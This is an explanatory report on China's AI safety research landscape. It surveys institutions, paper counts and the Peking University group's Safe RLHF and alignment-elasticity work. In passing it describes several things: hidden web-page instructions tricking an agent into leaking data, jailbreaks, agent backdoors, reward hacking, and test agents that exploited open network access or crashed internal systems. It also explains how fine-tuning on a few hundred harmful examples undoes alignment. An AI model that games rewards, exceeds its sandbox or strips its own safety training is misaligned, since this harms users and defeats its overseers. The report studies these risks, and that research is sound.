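# Who does AI safety research in China: universities, state laboratories and companies

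## The institutions that do AI safety research in China

AI safety research is technical work on preventing harm from AI systems. In China it involves several institutions that answer to different people. A company such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, trains a large language model and releases it. A university group in Beijing studies how such models fail, for example by deceiving their users. A state institute tests the model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires the company to register the model and carry out its own safety assessment (Ng 2024, *AI Policy in China*). The strongest Chinese models come from companies, while much of the published work on alignment and severe risks comes from universities and state laboratories. Whether developers apply the findings to their models depends a good deal on who runs these institutions and what they pay people to do.

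Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or humans losing control of the system. A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. For example, a tester might ask for help with a pathogen in several hundred wordings and count the refusals. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data stay private. The developer cannot recall the parameters after release, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, so testing before release matters more than for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

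### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English roughly distinguishes the two, using "safety" for avoiding accidental harm and "security" for resisting attack. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the word as "safety/security". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, explains that in official use *anquan* also covers public order and social stability.

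The warnings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, show the range of problems that a Chinese official could classify as *anquan*. In March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins, of web pages with hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, and of the agent misreading what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued an *anquan* manual, which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. Only the misreading of the user is an alignment problem. The rest are matters of ordinary computer security or information control.

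How much "safety work" China does depends on what is counted. A count of everything called *anquan* includes the teams that keep chatbots off forbidden political topics. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that one official test standard covers bias, privacy violations and political control over generated content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues from this overlap that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even if that is right, it is still useful to know how much research China does on alignment, misuse, loss of control and the tests for them. That narrower count excludes censorship, except where a company's legal duties combine it with the other work.

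Observers disagree about whether the official meaning is shifting. Alvin Wang Graylin concluded after the 2026 conference that regulators still care mainly about content and would not be receptive to proposals built around loss of control. Paul Triolo, writing in the same publication, saw a "major evolution in thinking" within a year. A few months earlier, a large state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026, however, the AI regulator itself was flagging loss of control and biological risks, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. This supports Triolo's view as far as what officials discuss, but does not yet establish what they require.

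### Five kinds of actor

The regulator's business is rules. The research, and the testing that sits next to it, happens in five other kinds of institution.

The Peking University alignment group works on getting language models to follow human intentions. The state funds it through the university's budget and research grants. The central authorities appoint the university's president and Party secretary, but the university chooses who leads a laboratory. Academics advance by publishing. Their students have poor prospects. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes an underfunded PhD track with a handful of jobs beyond it, and a general expectation that graduates who care about AI risk will eventually get a "real" job. Reputation is also a reward. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some Chinese experts take up safety largely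 to join an imagined global class of far-sighted technologists. However, most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, which is evidence against the idea that the concern about safety is all a show for foreigners.

Public money also supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory, meaning a research institute outside the ordinary university structure that government founded or mainly funds. According to IAPS, its main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus, although it has done a good deal of safety work. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent over a decade at IBM and then led AI at the online retailer JD.com. The authorities behind the laboratory presumably appointed him, and they have their own targets. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on four things: jobs,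 growth in business and tax revenue, innovation output and social stability. A laboratory that depends on such leaders has good reason to favour visible engineering results, and safety papers help it if they look like such results.

DeepSeek is a developer, a company that trains and releases its own large models. The hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it for years, and in 2026 it turned to outside investors to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Nobody appoints Liang. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that he held nearly 90 per cent of the company before the first outside round and arranged the deal to keep control. A developer's staff get ahead by making a better or cheaper model. Graylin found that Chinese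 frontier companies generally treat safety as something the rules require, and that several people he spoke to blamed American chip controls for leaving too little computing power for tests. That explanation is convenient for them, but it may be true.

The published record fits his description. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for a named model in 31 cases (3.6 per cent), and in only nine cases by launch day. The companies may have run tests and kept them private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American firms. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control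 dangers together, a gap that minor releases cannot explain.

The testing and standards bodies are closer to government. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which very likely sets its core budget and chooses its leaders. Its staff succeed when companies submit to their tests and ministries use their reports. Publishing at a machine-learning conference would be a bonus. The other such body that developers have to watch is TC260, the national committee that drafts AI safety standards.

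Concordia AI is an independent organisation. Ng, who works there, calls it a Beijing-based social enterprise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, does not formally report to any ministry or university, but independent organisations in China receive very little money. ChinaTalk attributes this to the rules for philanthropy rather than a shortage of rich people, since Forbes counts 539 billionaires in the country. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and its fourth article places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. These rules make it difficult for donors to fund an organisation with its own agenda on a sensitive technology.

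Concordia AI's staff have to be useful both to Chinese institutions and to foreigners who want to understand them. They wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists that framework. They also produce much of the English-language information about the whole field. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), for example, estimates that nearly 15 Chinese papers on frontier safety appear each month. Because Concordia AI takes part in the field and would like the world to take it seriously, it has some incentive to find the field flourishing. Its judgements of significance therefore deserve a little more caution than its dates and documents, which are easy to check.

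### Where the categories blur

Many of the important figures work in two kinds of institution at once. Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Zhang Bo heads Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells products for securing AI systems. Logogram notes that this gives him some incentive to stress the importance of security. Zhipu, a developer that uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of a Tsinghua research group. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) lists Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, as its co-founder. Anyone who sorts papers by institution has to choose which of an author's two affiliations to count, and that choice can determine whether a paper is classed as university or company research.

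The Shanghai AI Laboratory fits more than one category of institution. Triolo lists four roles that it holds at the same time: developer of frontier models, government-supported research institute, commercial operation and potential evaluator of its competitors' models. It also has a role in standards, because Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI. Triolo thinks the combination has a real advantage, because people who train large models learn how training and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour, which an outside tester cannot learn just by sending questions to a finished product. The disadvantage is that the laboratory is less independent as an evaluator. A company might well hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a rival, and Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand one. The China AI Safety and Development Association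 (CnAISDA), which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, does not solve this problem, since it is a network of existing institutions.

DeepSeek is harder to classify than the other companies. Graylin, writing in the summer of 2026, calls it "now partially state-owned". The national AI fund had by then put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which bought roughly 0.3 per cent of the company at the valuation of 351 billion yuan implied by one investor's stock-exchange filing. But the fund invested directly and kept its votes, while the other outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

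The description fitted better by the autumn, when DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and the state's share of the money rose to about 27 per cent, from 2 per cent in the first round. These figures come from The Information, as reported by the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网 in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that company records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors. The investment vehicle that holds the second-round money owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, and its investors have no votes, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). If each investor's share of the vehicle matches its share of the money, state investors own a little under 5 per cent of DeepSeek through it, and about 5 per cent in total.

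"Partially state-owned" is therefore accurate, but the shares give the state less control than the phrase suggests. Liang still decides what DeepSeek trains and how much testing it does, so it belongs with the developers. The state still has some influence over the company. Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the government will underwrite it in the long run, which would give it reason to accommodate the government whoever holds the votes. He also reports that central and local governments both want equity in AI start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because a state shareholder is a liability in foreign markets.

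### Chronology, 2023 to late 2026

The dates for 2024 come from Ng. Those for other years come from Concordia AI's newsletter, in particular issues #4, #19, #21, #23 and #26 and its special edition on the 2025 Shanghai conference.

- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the AI safety summit in Britain.
- February 2024: TC260 issues the technical document behind companies' safety self-assessments.
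- July 2024: A Communist Party plenum calls for a system to oversee AI safety.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes its first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch CnAISDA at the summit in Paris.
- Mid-2025: The first national standards on AI security appear in final form.
- July 2025: The Shanghai conference releases a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- September 2025: TC260 publishes version 2.0 of its framework.
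- October 2025: The legislature adds an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law.
- February 2026: CAICT adds frontier risks to its safety benchmark.
- March 2026: TC260's working group on AI safety holds its first meeting.
- May 2026: China and the United States announce an AI dialogue.
- July 2026: Xi Jinping attends the Shanghai conference for the first time.
- September 2026: TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its framework.
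- October 2026: News emerges of a new safety department at ByteDance and of new Chinese export controls on AI.

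## Counting the papers by type of institution

Counting papers by institution is a simple way to test whether universities and state laboratories lead Chinese safety research, but the result depends on which papers qualify and who gets the credit for a joint one. Nobody appears to have published the most useful figure, the share of papers that companies wrote.

The available evidence supports the claim fairly strongly for universities, which house most of the groups that publish regularly on frontier risks, but it is weaker for state laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a great deal, but without a figure for companies there is no way to tell whether state laboratories as a group publish more than companies. A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work, which may be most of a company's safety work.

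### What Concordia AI counts

The main source is a database that Concordia AI built for its 2024 report. It covers papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from April 2023 onward with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". Each paper must study a frontier model, in practice a large general-purpose model or an AI model for scientific research. The compilers include work on alignment, resistance to attack, misuse, tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They exclude work on military weapons, data security and the protection of model parameters against theft.

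This rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models, as Concordia AI acknowledges. Interpretability is the most affected, since researchers often do that work on small models. The rule is broader about subject matter, so a "frontier safety paper" in this database is not always about catastrophe. For example, Fudan University and ByteDance both published on watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's text so that others can recognise it as machine-made. Those papers count as much as Tianjin University's OpenEval, a set of tests for power-seeking, among other things.

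The average of nearly 15 papers a month covers only the last six months of the 2024 database. The average for the seven months before that was 6, which makes roughly 130 papers in all. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report in July 2026, with an interactive website. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China that month, used the site for Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* and put current output at 50 to 60 papers a month, which is his own approximate figure. He also describes the rise since 2023 as more than tenfold, from "a couple" of papers a month. Measured from the average of 6 in the 2024 report, the rise is between eightfold and tenfold.

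Some of this growth probably comes from the inclusion rule. A researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2022 and attacks on chatbots in 2024 would have entered the database with little change in research topic. As large models came to dominate machine learning, much ordinary work on robustness would have started to qualify in the same way.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) treats the growing number of papers as one sign among several that China sees AI safety as increasingly urgent. He says the momentum began in the elite technical community and later reached policy circles. If most of the papers come from universities, their number is good evidence of what professors and their funders care about, but rather poor evidence about the companies that train the models.

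### The eleven key groups

The 2024 report gives the most information about institutions in its list of key research groups. For each paper, the compilers at Concordia AI classed the last two or three authors as "anchor" authors, since in machine learning the senior researcher who guided the work is usually listed last. A group qualified if at least one member had anchored at least three papers in the database.

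Eleven groups qualified, down from thirteen on an October 2023 list with a lower bar. The compilers dropped five groups that had published too little since then, merged two at Tsinghua under the same leader, and added four. At least seven of the eleven belong to universities: two each at Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and one at Fudan. The list also includes the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and two company groups, ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia.

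Neither of those two entries shows a Chinese developer running a productive safety research team in China. Microsoft is American, and Concordia AI notes that ByteDance's relevant safety research came from staff in the United States. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included one of the ByteDance team's papers on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. That paper was about unlearning, which means making a trained model forget selected material.

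The anchor rule favours universities, though. A professor with six doctoral students can easily be the last author on three papers in a year, while a company engineer who helps with a joint paper is often listed somewhere in the middle. A report on a new model may list a hundred authors alphabetically, so being last doesn't show who was in charge. A company in which ten researchers had each anchored one paper would not qualify, even if it had produced more papers than a university group that did.

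In October 2026, ChinaTalk reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database. ChinaTalk does not explain how it credits joint papers, so some of these may also count as university papers. Other state institutions contribute too. According to Concordia AI, at least three government-backed institutes had published benchmarks or evaluations for frontier safety by the end of 2024. Still, up to nine-tenths of the papers come from outside the state laboratories, and the published figures do not rule out that companies produce more papers than state laboratories do.

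Labenz's impressions are consistent with a university-led field. He concluded that universities in China do the work that independent non-profits do in America, and Cognitive Revolution advises visitors looking for counterparts to those non-profits to expect professors. However, his impressions come from two weeks of meetings, not a survey, and attending the launch of a university safety centre at Tsinghua probably led him to meet more professors.

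### How to credit a joint paper

Suppose five people write a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Three, including the first author, work at Peking University. One works at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and one at Alibaba. There are three common ways to credit the paper.

Full counting gives one credit to every institution with at least one author. Fractional counting divides a single credit equally among the authors, so each of the five brings 0.2 to their employer. Lead-author counting gives the whole credit to the first author's institution. The last column of the table changes only the first author, who is now a doctoral student interning at Alibaba and lists both affiliations, and each institution gets half of the student's credit.

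| Method | Peking University | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Alibaba | Company share of credit | Company share with the intern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Fractional counting | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 30% |
| Lead author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The company share of the same paper can therefore be anything from zero to a half. Someone who wanted to favour the companies could also truthfully report that 100 per cent of the papers in this sample had a company author. Under the anchor rule, the result depends on the order of names. Alibaba gets no credit if its researcher is listed second, but it is among the anchors if the same researcher is listed last.

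Joint papers by universities and companies are common enough to affect the count. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, part of the internet company Tencent, studied backdoors in AI agents, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave. A Tsinghua group worked with the company RealAI to test whether doctored images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Concordia AI lists both papers. A full count would include each as both university and company research.

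Fractional counting is probably the best way to estimate who does the work, although it assumes that all authors contribute equally, which is doubtful for papers with several authors. Full counting is better for measuring how often companies take part. The choice matters little as long as researchers state their method and use the same one for companies and universities.

Interns are harder to classify because the paper does not show how much the company contributed to the work. A student may have used the company's computers and data for a year, or may have spent a summer there and finished the paper back at the university. Some students list only the university, some list both institutions, and some list the company first.

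### An independent count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, uses a different method to count AI safety research worldwide. Its *ai safety* page ranks organisations by their number of English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It uses full counting, so an organisation gets full credit for any article with at least one author from that organisation. Tsinghua ranks second in the world with 588 articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University with 646, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks third with 494.

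These numbers are far higher than those in the Concordia AI database. Tsinghua's total averages about eight articles a month over six years, more than half the monthly number Concordia found for the whole country in early 2024. ETO uses a much broader definition of safety research, and its period begins years before ChatGPT, so it includes plenty of work on small models that Concordia's stricter rule excludes.

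ETO's figures make state institutions look stronger. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national body that also trains students, but it is closer to a state-backed laboratory than to an ordinary university. Its total is large partly because it combines the papers of more than a hundred institutes. It features little in Concordia AI's account of frontier work, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the leading state institution. Which state institution looks strongest therefore depends on the definition, while Tsinghua does well under both.

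ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier edition with data up to the end of 2023, ranked Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest. Tsinghua was fifth and the rest of the top ten were American, so no Chinese company made the list. This is consistent with the claim that Chinese companies publish relatively little, but a company could miss the world top ten and still publish a lot by Chinese standards.

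The rankings are also unstable. Google led the table with data to 2023 but is missing from the top five in the table with data to 2024. A change in how ETO assigns articles to companies, or in which table it puts them, seems a likelier explanation than Google nearly ceasing to publish, and either change would affect Chinese companies too. ETO warns that some articles lack information about their authors' employers. Its count also excludes articles without an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. This probably lowers the counts for universities and state institutes more than those for companies, since Chinese-language journals mostly publish academics.

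### Work that the counts miss

A count of safety papers misses any safety research that companies publish only in the technical reports accompanying new models. The 31 releases with published safety results in the SemiAnalysis review give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The reviewers' standard was not especially demanding, since they counted tests of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks as well as tests of dangerous capabilities. According to The Indian Express, they found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 releases, and the disclosures for the remaining 13 were too vague to qualify.

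Even if each of those 31 sets of results counted as a full paper, they would add up to less than one month of Chinese output at the rate Labenz gives for 2026. Safety results in model reports are therefore too few to overturn the universities' lead. Cognitive Revolution gives a figure more favorable to the companies, that five in ten publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because a company that publishes results for one model and none for the next thirty still counts as one that publishes.

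Papers on methods are harder to classify than papers reporting test results. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops its main models, published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably during training. The paper deals with reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, reports its conclusion that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of optimising hard for an imperfect goal. Reward hacking is a familiar subject in alignment research, but it is also a practical problem for the people training the model, since an agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product. Whoever compiles a database has to decide whether such papers count as safety research, and including them could raise the company share considerably.

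Companies also leave a lot unpublished. Many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville. Their technical papers do describe agents that exploited network access left open in test environments, and some that crashed internal systems. A company that finds such a problem may fix it and never write it up. Companies have little incentive to publish, because a paper would reveal their training methods to competitors and make their failures public.

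Academics also have unpublished work, though usually only for a while. At an event around the 2026 Shanghai conference, Labenz saw a talk about confining dangerous knowledge to particular "experts", the specialised sub-networks that make up many large models. According to the slide, users of the method could switch off or remove the harmful experts when the model runs. Labenz and his team at Cognitive Revolution later searched in English and Chinese and found no paper. One may still appear, and the databases would then include it, but they will probably never include a company's internal test report.

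Papers also differ in quality, but the available measures of quality favour universities, as the counts do. Concordia AI checked whether the anchor authors in its eleven groups had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. Eight groups had at least one such person. These honours cover whole careers, so they are evidence that capable people have taken up safety, but little evidence of the quality of the safety papers themselves. They also depend on publishing, so they can miss an excellent engineer at DeepSeek who has never sought them.

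A raw count of papers gives more weight to groups that split their work into several papers. In November 2025 one Chinese group published a paper on attacks that make robot-control models fail. Five months later it published a defence, which trains the model to resist disturbances before teaching it the task. Cognitive Revolution cites the pair as typical of research anywhere. Both papers may well be useful, but they add twice as much to the monthly totals as a single paper covering the attack and the defence would.

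## The Peking University alignment group and academic incentives

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, which releases its code and data as PKU-Alignment, does the kind of work that puts universities ahead in paper counts. One of its best-known papers presents a way to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. In another, the group argues that such training is easy to undo. The group also worked with a developer on at least one model. Its record helps to test some common explanations of why Chinese academics choose to work on alignment.

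### Safe RLHF

Developers often align language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safe but unhelpful, while a detailed plan is helpful but unsafe. To pick the better answer, an annotator must decide how much each quality matters, and annotators will decide differently.

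In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The categories came from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset the same group had published a few months earlier. Most are predictable, such as terrorism, self-harm and child abuse, but one is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so even this safety work includes some content control.

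The two rankings train two models. The reward model gives higher scores to more helpful answers, and the cost model gives higher scores to more harmful ones. The cost model also learns from the safe and unsafe labels, which give its zero point a meaning: harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below. This lets the researchers set a limit on cost. Write R for the average reward of the language model's answers, C for their average cost and L for the limit. The task is then:

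maximise R, subject to C ≤ L

Dai and colleagues solve this with a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a limit into a penalty:

minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −R + λ(C − L)

The multiplier λ works like a price on harm. The algorithm keeps a running average of recent costs and adjusts the price as training goes on:

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (C − L))

Here α sets how fast λ changes. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit L was −3. Suppose the average cost is −1. That is on the harmless side of zero but exceeds the limit by 2, so λ rises from 1 to about 1.08, and it keeps rising until the model's answers become safer. If the average cost falls to −5, λ drops from 1 to about 0.92, and helpfulness counts for more again. At λ = 3, a reduction in cost would count three times as much as an equal gain in reward.

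The base model was Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters, which the group reproduced by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Dai and colleagues put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest version to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set.

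The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, according to the annotators. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means being preferred in about 89 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4, as a second judge, gave leads of 245 and 268 points respectively.

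A simpler method subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. The group tried seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF, though only GPT-4 judged that comparison. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately also made them more consistent. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

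These are good results for a small model, but Dai and colleagues wrote or selected the evaluation prompts themselves, and the method covers only single questions and answers, not longer conversations. They also first required every answer to be harmless, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. An average can hide a bad answer. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, and the model passes.

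Later papers try to fix weaknesses in Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the safety constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support, and proves that two new versions converge on the best solution. Such methods may need to try out altered versions of a model during training to collect feedback, and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires those versions to stay within the safety limits too. Other researchers have clearly built on Safe RLHF, but these papers don't show whether developers use it.

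### Why models resist alignment

The group's second paper, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), makes the achievement look less secure. It argues that a model tends to return to what it learned in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The paper appeared at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

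The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next word in a text a probability of one half, a standard coding scheme can store that word in one bit. If the probability is one eighth, the word takes three bits. Better predictions therefore mean shorter files, so training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text.

Ji and colleagues treat pre-training and alignment as a single compression job for a model of limited size. Such a model saves the most space by serving the larger dataset first, and the pre-training data are far larger than the alignment data. Now add a third, small dataset, such as a few hundred harmful answers. The paper's main theorem is that the model gets worse at both of the earlier datasets, but at very different speeds:

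rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k × rate of loss on pre-training data

Here k is the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large, the effects of alignment wear off roughly 1,000 times as fast as those of pre-training. The paper calls this "elasticity" and compares the datasets to two springs joined end to end, the weaker of which stretches more under the same pull.

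The theorem assumes that a few possible answers are very common and many are rare. The authors call this assumption the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the model as having learned all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order may well matter.

The first experiment tested whether it is easier to push a model back towards its original state than to push it further away. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on successive thirds of a dataset and saved copies along the way. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier copies, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss, meaning fewer prediction errors, in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to 0.096. The earlier copies may also have written answers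 that were easier to predict, which could explain the result.

The second experiment is closer to what an attacker would do. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. The tasks were writing positive film reviews and answering questions safely. Models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during training on the bad examples and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which fits the idea that the models had come close to their original state. Performance also fell faster in larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen, up to 7 billion parameters, than in smaller ones, and in versions of another small model that had more pre-training.

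Ji and colleagues did not follow a model through all of pre-training and alignment, citing cost. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to today's much larger systems. They also trained on example texts rather than with Safe RLHF, the group's own method, so the experiments do not establish that a model aligned with Safe RLHF would relapse as easily.

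If the result holds for larger models, it matters most for open-weight ones. The paper warns that better techniques for reversing alignment would make safety training much easier to get around, so a model could pass every test before release and still become dangerous after being trained on a few hundred harmful examples.

### The link with Baichuan

The group did have a route into a company, the Chinese developer Baichuan. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on two of the company's open-weight models, lists 55 authors, and a footnote gives seven of them, including Yaodong Yang, a Peking University affiliation. The report's first author, Aiyuan Yang, is a different person. A month later, six of the seven also appeared on the Safe RLHF paper, counting Juntao Dai, who also publishes as Josef Dai.

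The report lists its authors alphabetically and does not specify what each contributed. Judging by their specialisms, the seven probably helped with RLHF, safety training or safety tests. The clearest trace of the group's work is in the company's safety test set, which Yang and colleagues say was inspired by BeaverTails. Human annotators wrote 1,400 prompts in seven categories for this test set, and the company expanded them to 70,000.

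The larger Baichuan chat model scored 97.5 per cent on this set, against 92.3 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size. Almost all of the difference came from "sensitive topics", where Baichuan scored 87 per cent and Llama 53, while the two were within about a point of each other in the other six categories. "Sensitive topics" in a Chinese product presumably include political ones. If so, the academics' idea of sorting harms into categories was useful to the company partly because it also suited its obligations on content.

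Developers seem to have adopted the training method less readily. Baichuan had seven of the group's members on its author list but did not describe using the group's main idea, which is to keep helpfulness and harmlessness apart and put a limit on harm. Its account of its safety training describes a reward model that combined the two. This may simply be because the Safe RLHF paper was not yet out and Baichuan had a product to release.

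It is unclear what became of the link. Both Safe RLHF and the 2024 paper list Peking University as the only affiliation, and the 2024 paper's main experiments used models from Meta, Google and Alibaba but none from Baichuan. This suggests that the link did not become a lasting research partnership, but the evidence is weak because academics have good reasons to use widely tested models, and people can advise a company without writing papers about it.

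### Why academics choose alignment

The two papers give credible technical reasons for the work. Dai and colleagues wanted a model that is "helpful, safe, and willing to respond", and Ji and colleagues wanted to know why alignment is so fragile. The usual explanation also includes the career benefits of alignment research for academics, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these incentives than for others.

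Conference publication is the easiest academic incentive to document. BeaverTails appeared at NeurIPS and Safe RLHF at ICLR, two of the main machine-learning conferences, before the 2024 paper went to ACL. The author lists also suggest that credit matters to the researchers. Safe RLHF names four of its eight authors as equal first authors, and the ACL paper names five of its ten. This lets several students claim a first-author paper at a major conference, which helps considerably in academia and in company hiring.

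Cost is another likely reason. Baichuan trained its two models from scratch on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips. Very few university groups could do that, but many can do alignment research by fine-tuning a free model with 7 billion parameters and studying how it behaves.

Still, a professor who only wanted inexpensive papers could find easier projects. Dai and colleagues call their costs "substantial". They hired 70 annotators through a local firm at an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. If all 70 worked an eight-hour day, wages would total about $3,900 to $5,100 a day, before the firm's fee.

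The evidence on state grants is much more general. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports that the National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic research in China, is supporting many more projects by young scientists. Such schemes matter to people when they are choosing a field. In June 2026 the office in charge of a national "major project" on AI issued its first public call for proposals, according to a notice on the Chinese science news site 科学网, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026). Both are evidence of funding for AI researchers or for young scientists in general, but neither establishes that a professor gains by choosing alignment over, say, computer vision.

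Money specifically for safety is harder to find. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, but notes the lack of figures for targeted funding. Concordia AI's Brief #30, published on 15 October 2026, also covered funding. Professors may be paying for safety work out of general grants, which could explain why output has risen with so little visible money. A student on a machine-learning grant can write about jailbreaks, and nobody would record the grant as safety funding.

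Student demand probably helps as well. The ChinaTalk article describes meeting many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, and suggests that the main obstacle is money rather than lack of concern. If so, a professor who offers places in the field can choose among strong applicants. But someone who writes about AI safety will tend to meet people who care about it, so these encounters are weak evidence of how many students are interested.

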